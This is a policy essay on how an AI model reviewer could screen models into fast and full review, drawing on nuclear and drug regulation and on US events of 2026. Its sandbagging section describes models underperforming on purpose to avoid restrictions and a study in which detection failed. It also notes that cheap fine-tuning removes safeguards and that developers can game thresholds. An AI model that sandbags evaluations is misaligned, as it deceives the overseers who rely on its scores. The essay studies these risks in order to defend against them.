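Lower-risk models should get a faster route, provided the first screen is hard to game and models near the threshold get the full review. A faster route would let a small review body spend most of its time on the few models that could do serious harm. The main danger is that the screen wrongly classes a powerful model as lower-risk, and the model reaches the public after only a brief check.

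### How review tiers work

The developer would first file basic facts, such as the computing power used for training, its own test results and its release plan. The reviewer would check them and run a set of automated tests, which would take a few days by UK AISI's early estimate. A model clearly below the threshold would then get a short review, mainly to confirm that the filing was accurate and the safeguards worked. A model near or above the threshold would get the full review, including expert attacks on its safeguards.

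Suppose a reviewer receives 20 models a year, and a full review occupies one team for 30 days. Full reviews of all 20 would take 600 team-days. If every model got a three-day screen, then 14 got a five-day short review and six got a full review, the total would be 310 team-days. The six full reviews would still take 30 days each, but those models would spend less time waiting for review.

### What each screen misses

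| Screen | Example | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, 10²⁶ in the FRONTIER Act | Developers can estimate it before training starts | Efficient training, new tools, extra computing power during use |
| Tested capability | The classified cyber benchmark under the June order | Measures the danger itself | Abilities that nobody tested or managed to draw out |
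| Developer size | The revenue and spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act | Spares small companies the cost | A small company with a powerful model |
| Manner of release | Different rules for hosted models and published weights | Shows whether a mistake is reversible | Internal use and stolen weights |

A compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. In the EU, a company can argue that its model is safe enough despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate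 a model below it.

Developer size is the weakest of these screens because it measures a company's ability to pay for a review rather than the danger of its model. Size would make more sense as a basis for setting fees. A high result on any one of the other screens should send a model to full review, since each catches some models that the others miss.

### Part 53 and the proposed Part 57

Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework, became final in March 2026, with an effective date of 29 April (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, 2026). Companies can choose it for any type of reactor. The older rules assumed a water-cooled design, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions (NRC, 2026).

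Part 53 adjusts its requirements to the risk of each design. The company estimates which accidents could happen, how likely they are and how much harm they would do. That analysis is central to deciding which equipment counts as safety equipment and how much emergency planning and security the plant needs, as the law firm K&L Gates (2026) explains in *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings*.

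In spring 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed Part 57, a rule that would create a separate, faster licensing route for microreactors and other designs with similar risks. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that construction permits and operating licences could take six months to a year. As of September, the NRC planned to issue the final rule in 2027.

According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, a reactor would have to pass two tests to use this licensing route. An accident must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from a CT scan, and the reactor must not contain more than ten metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

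The fuel limit is a backstop in case the dose calculation is wrong. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) says the NRC asked for comments on replacing the limit with a performance-based test. An AI law could similarly use a capability test as its main screen and a compute limit as the backstop. Compute is a cruder measure of danger, but a model's poor answers on a test can't lower it.

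Whether a design qualifies under the proposal also depends on how the company calculates the dose. It could assume a deliberately pessimistic accident or leave out physically unrealistic assumptions, and a borderline design might pass only the second calculation. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* adds that Parts 53 and 57 both set a 1-rem limit, but Part 53 applies it to the first 96 hours after an accident and Part 57 to the accident's whole duration. An AI threshold would be just as ambiguous unless the law or the reviewer specified which tools and how much computing power a model gets during the test.

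State attorneys general object that Part 57 contains little technical guidance beyond the two entry tests. Their comments, published by the California Attorney General, also criticise provisions that would shield approved designs from later challenges. Giving approved AI models the same protection would be a serious mistake, because testers often discover new abilities in a model months after its release.

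### Credit for another agency's approval

In late 2026 the NRC finalised a rule for reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised and tested. Previously, a company with a new design had to prove its safety features through analysis, tests and experience, or by testing a prototype. The rule also lets it use the earlier authorisation as evidence, but it must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

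The Energy Department promotes nuclear power and helps fund some projects, so critics doubt that it can judge them impartially. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS, two groups that oppose nuclear power, argue in *Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2026) that the NRC could accept the department's safety findings without verifying them. The groups point out that earlier reactors with Energy Department funding, including Kemmerer, still went through ordinary NRC licensing.

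NPR reported that the department had also secretly rewritten the directives it uses to authorise test reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, responding in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (Lyman, 2026), said the changes removed hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much more to the companies' discretion.

The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review," FedScoop reported. The NRC also added a subsection clarifying that the safety standards remain the same. NRC staff can watch the other departments' reviews, ask questions and give their views, according to Camacho's *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (2026). The reactor company Aalo Atomics had already invited NRC observers to a design review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC updates* (2026).

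The reply is convincing about the NRC's legal powers but less convincing about what its staff will do. Trump ordered the agency to focus solely on new risks and not revisit those the other departments had addressed. In its April proposal, the NRC (2026) expected to save money by not repeating the departments' technical reviews, although it could not estimate how much. Staff will save less time the more carefully they check the earlier findings.

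A reasonable compromise would be for an AI reviewer to accept another agency's test data but not its conclusions. If a defence agency had tested a model before buying it, for example, its records would save the reviewer days of work. But the defence agency wants to use the model, so it should not decide whether the model is safe for everyone else.

### Faster routes for drugs and medical devices

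The FDA's faster drug routes favour medicines for serious diseases, where patients have the most to gain, and do not require the drug to be low-risk. Some change only the timing or the amount of help a company gets. Priority review has a shorter deadline, fast-track status lets a company submit its application in parts, and breakthrough status brings more advice from senior staff.

Accelerated approval also changes the evidence a drug needs. For example, the FDA can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

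Drugs approved through the faster routes have had more safety problems after approval. A 2017 study in the *BMJ* by Sana Mostaghim and colleagues found that their labels had 48% more changes to the most serious warnings than those of comparable drugs. In the *JAMA* study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, the rate of safety events was 2.2 times as high for drugs given accelerated approval as for other drugs. Part of the difference may arise because a new treatment for a deadly disease is often more toxic than another drug for high blood pressure.

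The follow-up trials can also be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. An AI developer allowed to release a model early in return for later tests would need a firm deadline for finishing them.

Under the "510(k)" process, a company can sell many types of medical device after showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It usually does not need a clinical trial. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that could seriously harm or kill patients, and found that 71% of the devices had come through this route and 19% through full approval. This does not prove that the route is more dangerous, because far more devices use it.

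Better evidence comes from comparing devices within the route. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that a device was about six times as likely to have the most serious type of recall if the older device it resembled had also had one. Clearing devices based on their similarity to older ones had apparently allowed some faults to carry over.

Small differences can also add up. DePuy recalled a metal hip implant in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery. Its clearance relied on a chain of comparisons that researchers later traced back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each device may have resembled the one before, but the implant combined features that nobody had tested together in patients.

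### Updated and fine-tuned models

The similarity approach is attractive for AI because developers update their models often. A reviewer could clear a minor update in days by comparing it with a model it had already tested, but it would be hard to decide in what ways the two must be similar.

Computing power is a poor measure of how similar two models are. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Much smaller changes can remove a safeguard. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with nearly any harmful request.

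Comparing test results is better, provided that the baseline is always the last version that had a full review. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and each of six updates adds five percentage points. With 100 attempts per version, each update's gain over the previous version is smaller than one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it would look like noise. After the sixth update, the model completes 50% of the tasks, and its gain over the reviewed version is more than four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be noise.

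### Measurement error near the threshold

A test score is only an estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a model scores one standard error below the threshold, measurement errors are normally distributed, and the reviewer knows nothing else about the model. There is about a 16% chance that its true ability is above the threshold. A reviewer that checked only whether the score was below the threshold would still send the model to the short review.

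A safety margin reduces this risk by also sending models just below the threshold to full review. To see how many extra reviews this would require, suppose 100 models have true abilities spread evenly between 0 and 100, the threshold is 70 and the standard error is 5 points.

| Full review starts at | Full reviews | Chance that a model scoring just below this is really above 70 | Models above 70 that miss full review |
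|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (no margin) | 30 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 65 (one standard error) | 35 | 16% | 0.4 |
| 60 (two standard errors) | 40 | 2% | 0.04 |

The first five extra reviews catch about 1.6 dangerous models on average, or one for every three reviews. The next five catch fewer than 0.4, or one for every 13. Each set of five takes 150 team-days, at 30 per review, so the second set is worthwhile only if a missed model could do very serious harm.

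Running four times as many independent attempts would halve the standard error to 2.5 points, so a margin of two standard errors would require five extra reviews instead of ten. Near the threshold, this extra testing is probably the best use of a reviewer's money.

The calculation assumes that no developer aims to land just below the threshold. If developers can run the same tests in advance, they may stop improving a model's score at 64, or choose the checkpoint that happened to score lowest. The reviewer should keep some of its tests secret and vary the margin's exact position.

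### Deliberate underperformance

Extra attempts do not help if a model is sandbagging, which means scoring low on purpose. A developer could train a model to fail dangerous-looking tasks during a review. A model might also sandbag without anyone intending it, if it recognised the test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. A faster route for low scorers gives developers more reason to sandbag.

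In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), UK AISI and its partners had one team prepare five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Asking questions and reading the answers did not work, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well.

Brief training on a correct example of the task restored the hidden ability. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. This matters less when screening models for a faster route than it would when making an accusation of sandbagging. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary full review, and the higher score still shows what someone with the weights could get the model to do.

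A developer that wants the short review should have to let the reviewer train a copy of the model. The model should go to full review if the developer refuses, or if it used very high training compute but scores surprisingly low.

### Tests by another country's institute

Several countries may want to test the same model in the same month. The US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, so sharing the work is feasible. If countries accepted each other's results, a developer could avoid repeating tests and the institutes could specialise.

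The United States and the EU accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. AI institutes could take the same cautious approach, sharing evidence but making separate decisions. If one institute's decision applied everywhere, a developer could take its model to the most lenient one.

The evidence would also have to concern the same product. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an earlier checkpoint, so a country that had relied on them would have underestimated the model. An institute that wants its tests credited should specify the checkpoint, safeguards, tools and computing limit, and hand over the full records. The receiving institute could then repeat a random sample of the tests in a day or two.

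Full records of cyber or biological tests may be too sensitive to send abroad. In those cases a summary could justify skipping a few routine tests, but it should not qualify a model for the short review.

### Moving a model up after release

A model can become more dangerous after it passes a screen if its developer adds tools or raises computing limits, or if outsiders find a better scaffold. The reviewer should therefore screen released models again at regular intervals, using the best methods available at the time. A serious incident or a widely available jailbreak should trigger a new screen at once.

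If the new score falls within the safety margin, the model should move to full review with its own deadline. During that review, existing customers could normally keep using a hosted model, but the developer would stop adding tools and new high-risk users. Withdrawing the model from all customers would be justified only if the danger were severe enough for a stop order. If models were withdrawn in less severe cases, developers would have a strong reason to hide new evidence about them.

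None of this works for published weights, so a model whose developer plans to publish them should need a wider safety margin to qualify for the short review. The reviewer should also test the model with its safeguards removed and after further training.

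## Where in government should the reviewer sit?

The work of review should probably be divided among several bodies. A technical institute could test models, a cabinet member could suspend a dangerous one for about two weeks, and a judge could decide on any longer suspension. The traditional American alternative is an independent commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court greatly weakened that option by letting the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A commission with a veto over AI models would almost certainly fall under the same ruling.

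### Six parts of independence

Independence from the executive is easier to judge as six separate questions:

- Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them without giving a reason?
- Who can cut the budget?
- Who sets the general rules, such as the score at which a model counts as dangerous?
- Can a politician order a particular result for a particular model?
- Can the reviewer publish findings that embarrass the government or a developer?
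- Can a developer, or anyone else, ask a court to overturn a decision?

A weakness in one part of a regulator's independence can undo the protection in another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and the president controlled the director. In February 2025 the new acting director, chosen by Trump, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter.

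### Changes of leadership at CAISI

CAISI has no statute of its own, so nothing guarantees its director a fixed term. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

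One can reasonably object to putting a developer's recent employee in charge of testing its models, but that objection would apply equally to Burns's time at OpenAI. Yet the Post's account, as MeriTalk relays it, mentions only Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is also milder, since the official can stay out of decisions about a former employer.

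Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of CAISI, its third leader since April.

White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing evaluations until the June executive order was in place. This comes from a secondary account, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by then. In July, NDTV described the office as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions.

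The evidence about CAISI's independence concerns who ran the office and what the public could read, and CAISI had no formal protection for either. Nobody has reported that officials changed a CAISI test result.

### Why the government acted against Anthropic in June

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives the fullest account of the government's reasons, relying mostly on unnamed officials.

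The White House had two security concerns. A couple of weeks before the letter, it learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, and it threatened Anthropic with export controls. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models, and the government imposed the controls the next night.

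Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June order and of releasing a model it knew people might jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first dismissed the jailbreak report as "not a real issue". A White House official said the government had not wanted to take this step but had no choice.

Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the foreign organisation was a global telecoms company. The source said Anthropic had withdrawn that company's access without needing to be threatened, and had never refused to deal with the jailbreak.

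The security concerns were serious. A government has good reason to act if an adversary may have a model with exceptional hacking ability, and export controls exist partly for such cases. The complaint about the June order is much weaker because the order was voluntary. Anthropic could not have broken it, and punishing a company for not following a voluntary order makes the order compulsory.

Some other remarks had nothing to do with security. Officials disliked Anthropic's choice of a cybersecurity expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". One source thought that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, the answer might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", but a company cannot test whether it meets a standard like that.

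Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". A White House official said that dispute was completely unrelated to the suspension. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, because the president oversees both departments and the government published no findings. If an independent reviewer with no stake in the Pentagon dispute had confirmed the danger, the suspension would have been much harder to dismiss as retaliation.

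Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the controls in court. The main US export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but these are harder to win than an argument that officials misread the evidence.

### The debate over de facto licensing

Some observers think the administration has already created an approval regime without legislation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually affect other developers.

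The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It cites the controls on Anthropic, the handling of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished August framework. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together they let the president decide which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

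The Center for American Progress also gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

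The administration replies that companies decide when to release their models. The public evidence for de facto licensing also covers only three models from two companies, all in June and July. A licensing system normally applies to every company in a class, and nobody has shown that this arrangement does.

The arrangement therefore falls short of licensing, but it may be worse for developers than a licensing law. A licence applicant knows what to submit, who decides and where to appeal. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI faced officials who could badly damage their businesses without following a published procedure.

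### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

For most of the past century, Congress could protect a regulator's members by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this kind of protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of those reasons. Humphrey died, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled for the estate because it considered the commission's work closer to that of a legislature or a court than to the executive's.

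In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the subordinates who use it. He considered the FTC executive because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues on behalf of the United States.

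An AI reviewer would probably have at least one of these powers. It would be writing a rule if it set the threshold for a dangerous model, and deciding a company's case if it refused to permit a release. Even a reviewer that had to ask a judge for a stop order would be suing for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. It calls the long-term effects difficult to predict, because the ruling covers only the FTC.

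The decision leaves some possible exceptions:

- *The Federal Reserve.* On the same day the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. An AI reviewer has no comparable history on either reading.
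- *Specialised courts.* The justices did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court.
- *Bodies that only investigate and inform.* The opinion accepts that some offices created by Congress have no executive power. A body that tested models and reported the results might qualify, but its position would be weaker if it could force developers to hand their models over.
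- *Lower-ranking officials.* The Court did not say whether the president can directly dismiss someone whom a department head appointed. The director of CAISI could be in this group.

When the Supreme Court finds a protection against dismissal unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that provision and leaves the agency's other powers in place. If Congress ignored the ruling and gave a commission with this protection a veto over AI models, the president could therefore end up controlling the veto. To prevent this, Congress could provide that the veto lapses if a court removes the protection.

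Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice and would cause "chaos" for courts and agencies. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that Roberts selected historical evidence to fit his conclusion. Both may be right about the history, but anyone drafting an AI law in 2027 has to comply with the six-justice majority's decision.

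Presidents also have other means of control. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 requires White House review of significant rules and directs the president's budget office to adjust independent agencies' spending to suit the president's policies. It also forbids the agencies' staff to advance an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Before *Slaughter*, a commissioner who resisted such instructions could at least claim legal protection from dismissal.

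### The options compared

The commission and the court in this table are designs for a future law, and the other bodies exist.

| Body | Appointment and removal | Budget | General rules | Single decisions | Publication | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department, no fixed term | Part of the Commerce Department's | Commerce and the White House | Tests only | White House reportedly stopped it in June 2026 | Little to challenge |
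| Security agencies under the June order | President can dismiss their heads | Each agency's own | NSA director sets the threshold | NSA director decides which models are covered | Classified | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Commission with a veto | President and Senate appoint; president can probably dismiss | Congress, subject to White House controls | Commission, after White House review | Commission votes | Commission, within limits set by law | Yes |
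| Court that approves stop orders | Judges serve for life | Congress, which cannot cut judges' pay | Congress | Judge, once the government applies | Usually public, with secret evidence sealed | Appeal to a higher court |
| UK AISI | Civil servants under a minister | Part of a department's | Department | Tests only | Publishes, but ministers could intervene | Little to challenge |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Part of the Commission's | EU law, with guidance from the Commission | Commission | Limited by trade secrets | Yes, in the EU courts |
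| Super Intelligence Force | President names its leaders | None announced | None known | None known | White House statements | Nothing to challenge yet |

The judge is the only decision-maker in the table whom a president clearly cannot dismiss. But a court cannot test a model, and it has to wait for someone to bring a case. If the president did not want to stop a model, the Commerce Department could choose not to apply to the court.

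UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its independence depends on civil service rules and ministers' restraint. In February 2025 ministers shifted its emphasis from safety to security without passing a law. A statute might not have protected it much better. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which was created by statute, and installed a former head of Amazon's UK business as interim chair.

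The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies, because the Commission can act on its findings. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. But the Commission also promotes Europe's technology industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so a decision against an American developer could become part of a larger bargain.

The Super Intelligence Force is the newest of these bodies and the hardest to place within government. Trump announced it on 4 October without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the head of the federal personnel office and a defence undersecretary.

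Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late warnings. However, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, and no published account describes the task force as having power to test, approve or stop a model.

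Trump created the group to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That purpose would be a problem if the group later gained such powers, because it would then have to both promote and regulate AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same two duties for nuclear power until Congress abolished it.

The Justice Department has set up a companion task force to be its main contact with Clayton's group. The companion task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This coordination can prevent duplicated work, but it also gives political appointees a chance to intervene in a single company's case.

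### The case for political control

Roberts's main argument for presidential control is accountability. If one elected person is in charge, voters know whom to blame for a bad decision. If a commission blocked a model that might have sped up medical research, or cleared one that criminals then used in a disastrous attack, voters could not remove its members.

He adds that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress. An AI commission might learn to please the members of the committees that control its budget, including those with a large developer in their district.

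But accountability requires voters to know what the government did. The August framework is still unpublished, and the White House denied having given permission for GPT-5.6. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for an approval that officials deny giving. A president close to an election may also prefer to allow the release of a popular model and deal with the consequences later.

The need for secret intelligence is a better argument for involving the executive. The NSA may know that a hostile state has stolen a model or is preparing an attack that the model would make easier, and ordinary testing would not reveal either. But a reviewer can see secret evidence without working for the president. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, who have life tenure as federal judges, read classified applications for surveillance. That court usually hears only from the government,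 though, and has approved nearly all the applications it received. A similar court for AI would need a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the developer's side.

In the June case, the executive imposed export controls about a day after Jassy's telephone call. A commission that had to hold a hearing could not have acted that quickly. A judge might come close, since a federal court can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once.

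Speed matters most at the start of an emergency. Once the models were offline, the government had time to write down its evidence and let someone else examine it. The arguments for political control are therefore strong for a brief emergency suspension but weak for routine reviews or restrictions that last months.

### Safeguards that do not depend on protection from dismissal

A president can dismiss an official who applies a statute but cannot lawfully change the statute by doing so. If Congress specified what kind of test result justified a stop order, a new appointee would have to apply the same standard. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and the legal interpretations that Executive Order 14215 imposes on staff do not bind judges. AI tests go out of date quickly, though, so Congress would have to leave many details to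 officials whom the president can replace.

Written findings make interference harder to hide. The law could require technical staff to sign their conclusions and let the agency head overrule them only with a written explanation. The staff would still need some job security, but the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may also affect protections for the civil service.

Judicial review protects developers from an unjustified refusal better than it protects the public from an unjustified approval. A company that loses sales has a clear injury and money for lawyers. Someone who fears a future cyberattack usually cannot show the concrete harm that federal courts require, and judges rarely order an agency to use a power it has chosen not to exercise. They also tend to defer to agencies on scientific predictions, as the Supreme Court did in a 1983 case about nuclear waste. Courts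 would therefore be less likely to stop a president from securing approval for a favoured developer than from blocking approval for a critic.

The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can also write voting rules for a commission. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to act, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But if the president dismissed the other party's two members and left their seats empty, the commission could not act. Every new model would then be stuck if the law required approval before release, or would go out unchecked if the law allowed release at the deadline.

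The Center for American Progress proposes letting Congress override a decision to restrict a model, but an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his concurring opinion in *Slaughter* that Congress may likewise need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it gave to agencies it thought were independent. An expiry date would avoid this problem. If an AI law lapsed after, say, five years, the president would need Congress's agreement to keep the power.

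Dividing the work offers the most protection, because a president would have to influence several institutions at once. Congress could place the testing body under its own authority, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove cannot carry out laws, so this body could test and report but could not block a release. The Commerce Department would have to enforce developers' duty to provide access, and the president could still ignore a worrying result. But the White House could not replace the testers or stop them from telling Congress what they found.

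Under this arrangement, Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The testing body would then have examined the reported jailbreak, and Commerce would have needed a judge's approval to continue the suspension past 26 June. Anthropic would have seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it. The models might have returned a few days sooner if the jailbreak was as narrow as the company claimed. If the danger was real, the government would have had an independent finding to support the suspension.

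## How can a reviewer be quick without depending on the developers?

A reviewer can be quick and independent if it has public money, a legal right to test models, and staff with time to spare when a model arrives. A reviewer that lacks these has to rely on the companies it is supposed to check for access, expertise or test methods. As long as the United States has only about five frontier developers, government testers should do most of the testing. Private evaluators are a useful check on the government, provided that developers do not choose or pay them directly.

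### Access, test methods and staff

CAISI and UK AISI test models by agreement with developers, so a developer can withhold a model, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. An institute that publishes a harsh report therefore risks losing access to the next model. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but only a legal duty to provide access would remove the pressure to do so.

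Gifts from developers can also make a reviewer dependent on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have promised a planned British biosecurity laboratory £200 million of credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. That laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but a body that decided whether models could be released should buy its own computing, because a donor could decline to renew its gift after an unfavourable decision.

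CAISI also relies on developers for political support. After the White House stopped CAISI's public reports, OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the office's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The company has also asked for more money for CAISI. The requests may be sincere and the money is badly needed, but a regulator is in a weak position if the companies it regulates are its best advocates in budget talks.

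Developers can also influence a review less visibly, through its test methods. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers and use data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could enforce the industry's own standard. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants the methods published, outsiders to validate them, and the public body to decide the final wording. The reviewer could publish only the general method and a few sample tasks, to keep developers from training their models on the tests.

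Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. UK AISI says its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty". Someone on a two-year tour may soon be applying to a developer for a job.

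Khan considers it almost unavoidable that staff will move between the regulator and industry, and recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods. A long ban on returning to industry would put off good applicants, since the government already pays much less than industry does. Applicants would more readily accept a ban of six months to a year on joining a company whose model they had reviewed, especially if the government paid them a salary for that time.

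### Fees from the companies under review

The FDA charges more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data, and industry fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. The pressure on the agency comes from renewing the fee programme, because every five years the FDA negotiates the fees and review goals with the industry before Congress votes on them. This gives companies a say in how fast their regulator must work.

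The money from fees clearly helped the FDA review drugs faster. Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2003 that the number of staff affected approval times more than whether fees or taxes funded them. The effect of fees on the agency's judgment is much harder to isolate, because the fees and the deadlines were introduced together.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses. It charges most applicants roughly $300 an hour and, since the ADVANCE Act, developers of advanced reactors about half that. Each extra question from the staff costs the applicant money, so applicants have a reason to complain about thorough reviewers. Yet the NRC's reviews were slow for decades and then became faster while it still charged by the hour, so fees alone evidently do not determine a regulator's speed. There is little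 evidence about whether fees have changed the NRC's safety findings.

For AI, an annual levy on all large developers would be safer than a charge for each review. If five companies split a budget of $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year, about 0.5% of the yearly spending at which the FRONTIER Act's evaluator requirement would apply. But each company would provide a fifth of the reviewer's income. The Treasury should therefore collect the levy and pay the reviewer a fixed amount, so that a merger or a company's refusal to pay does not force the reviewer to lay off testers.

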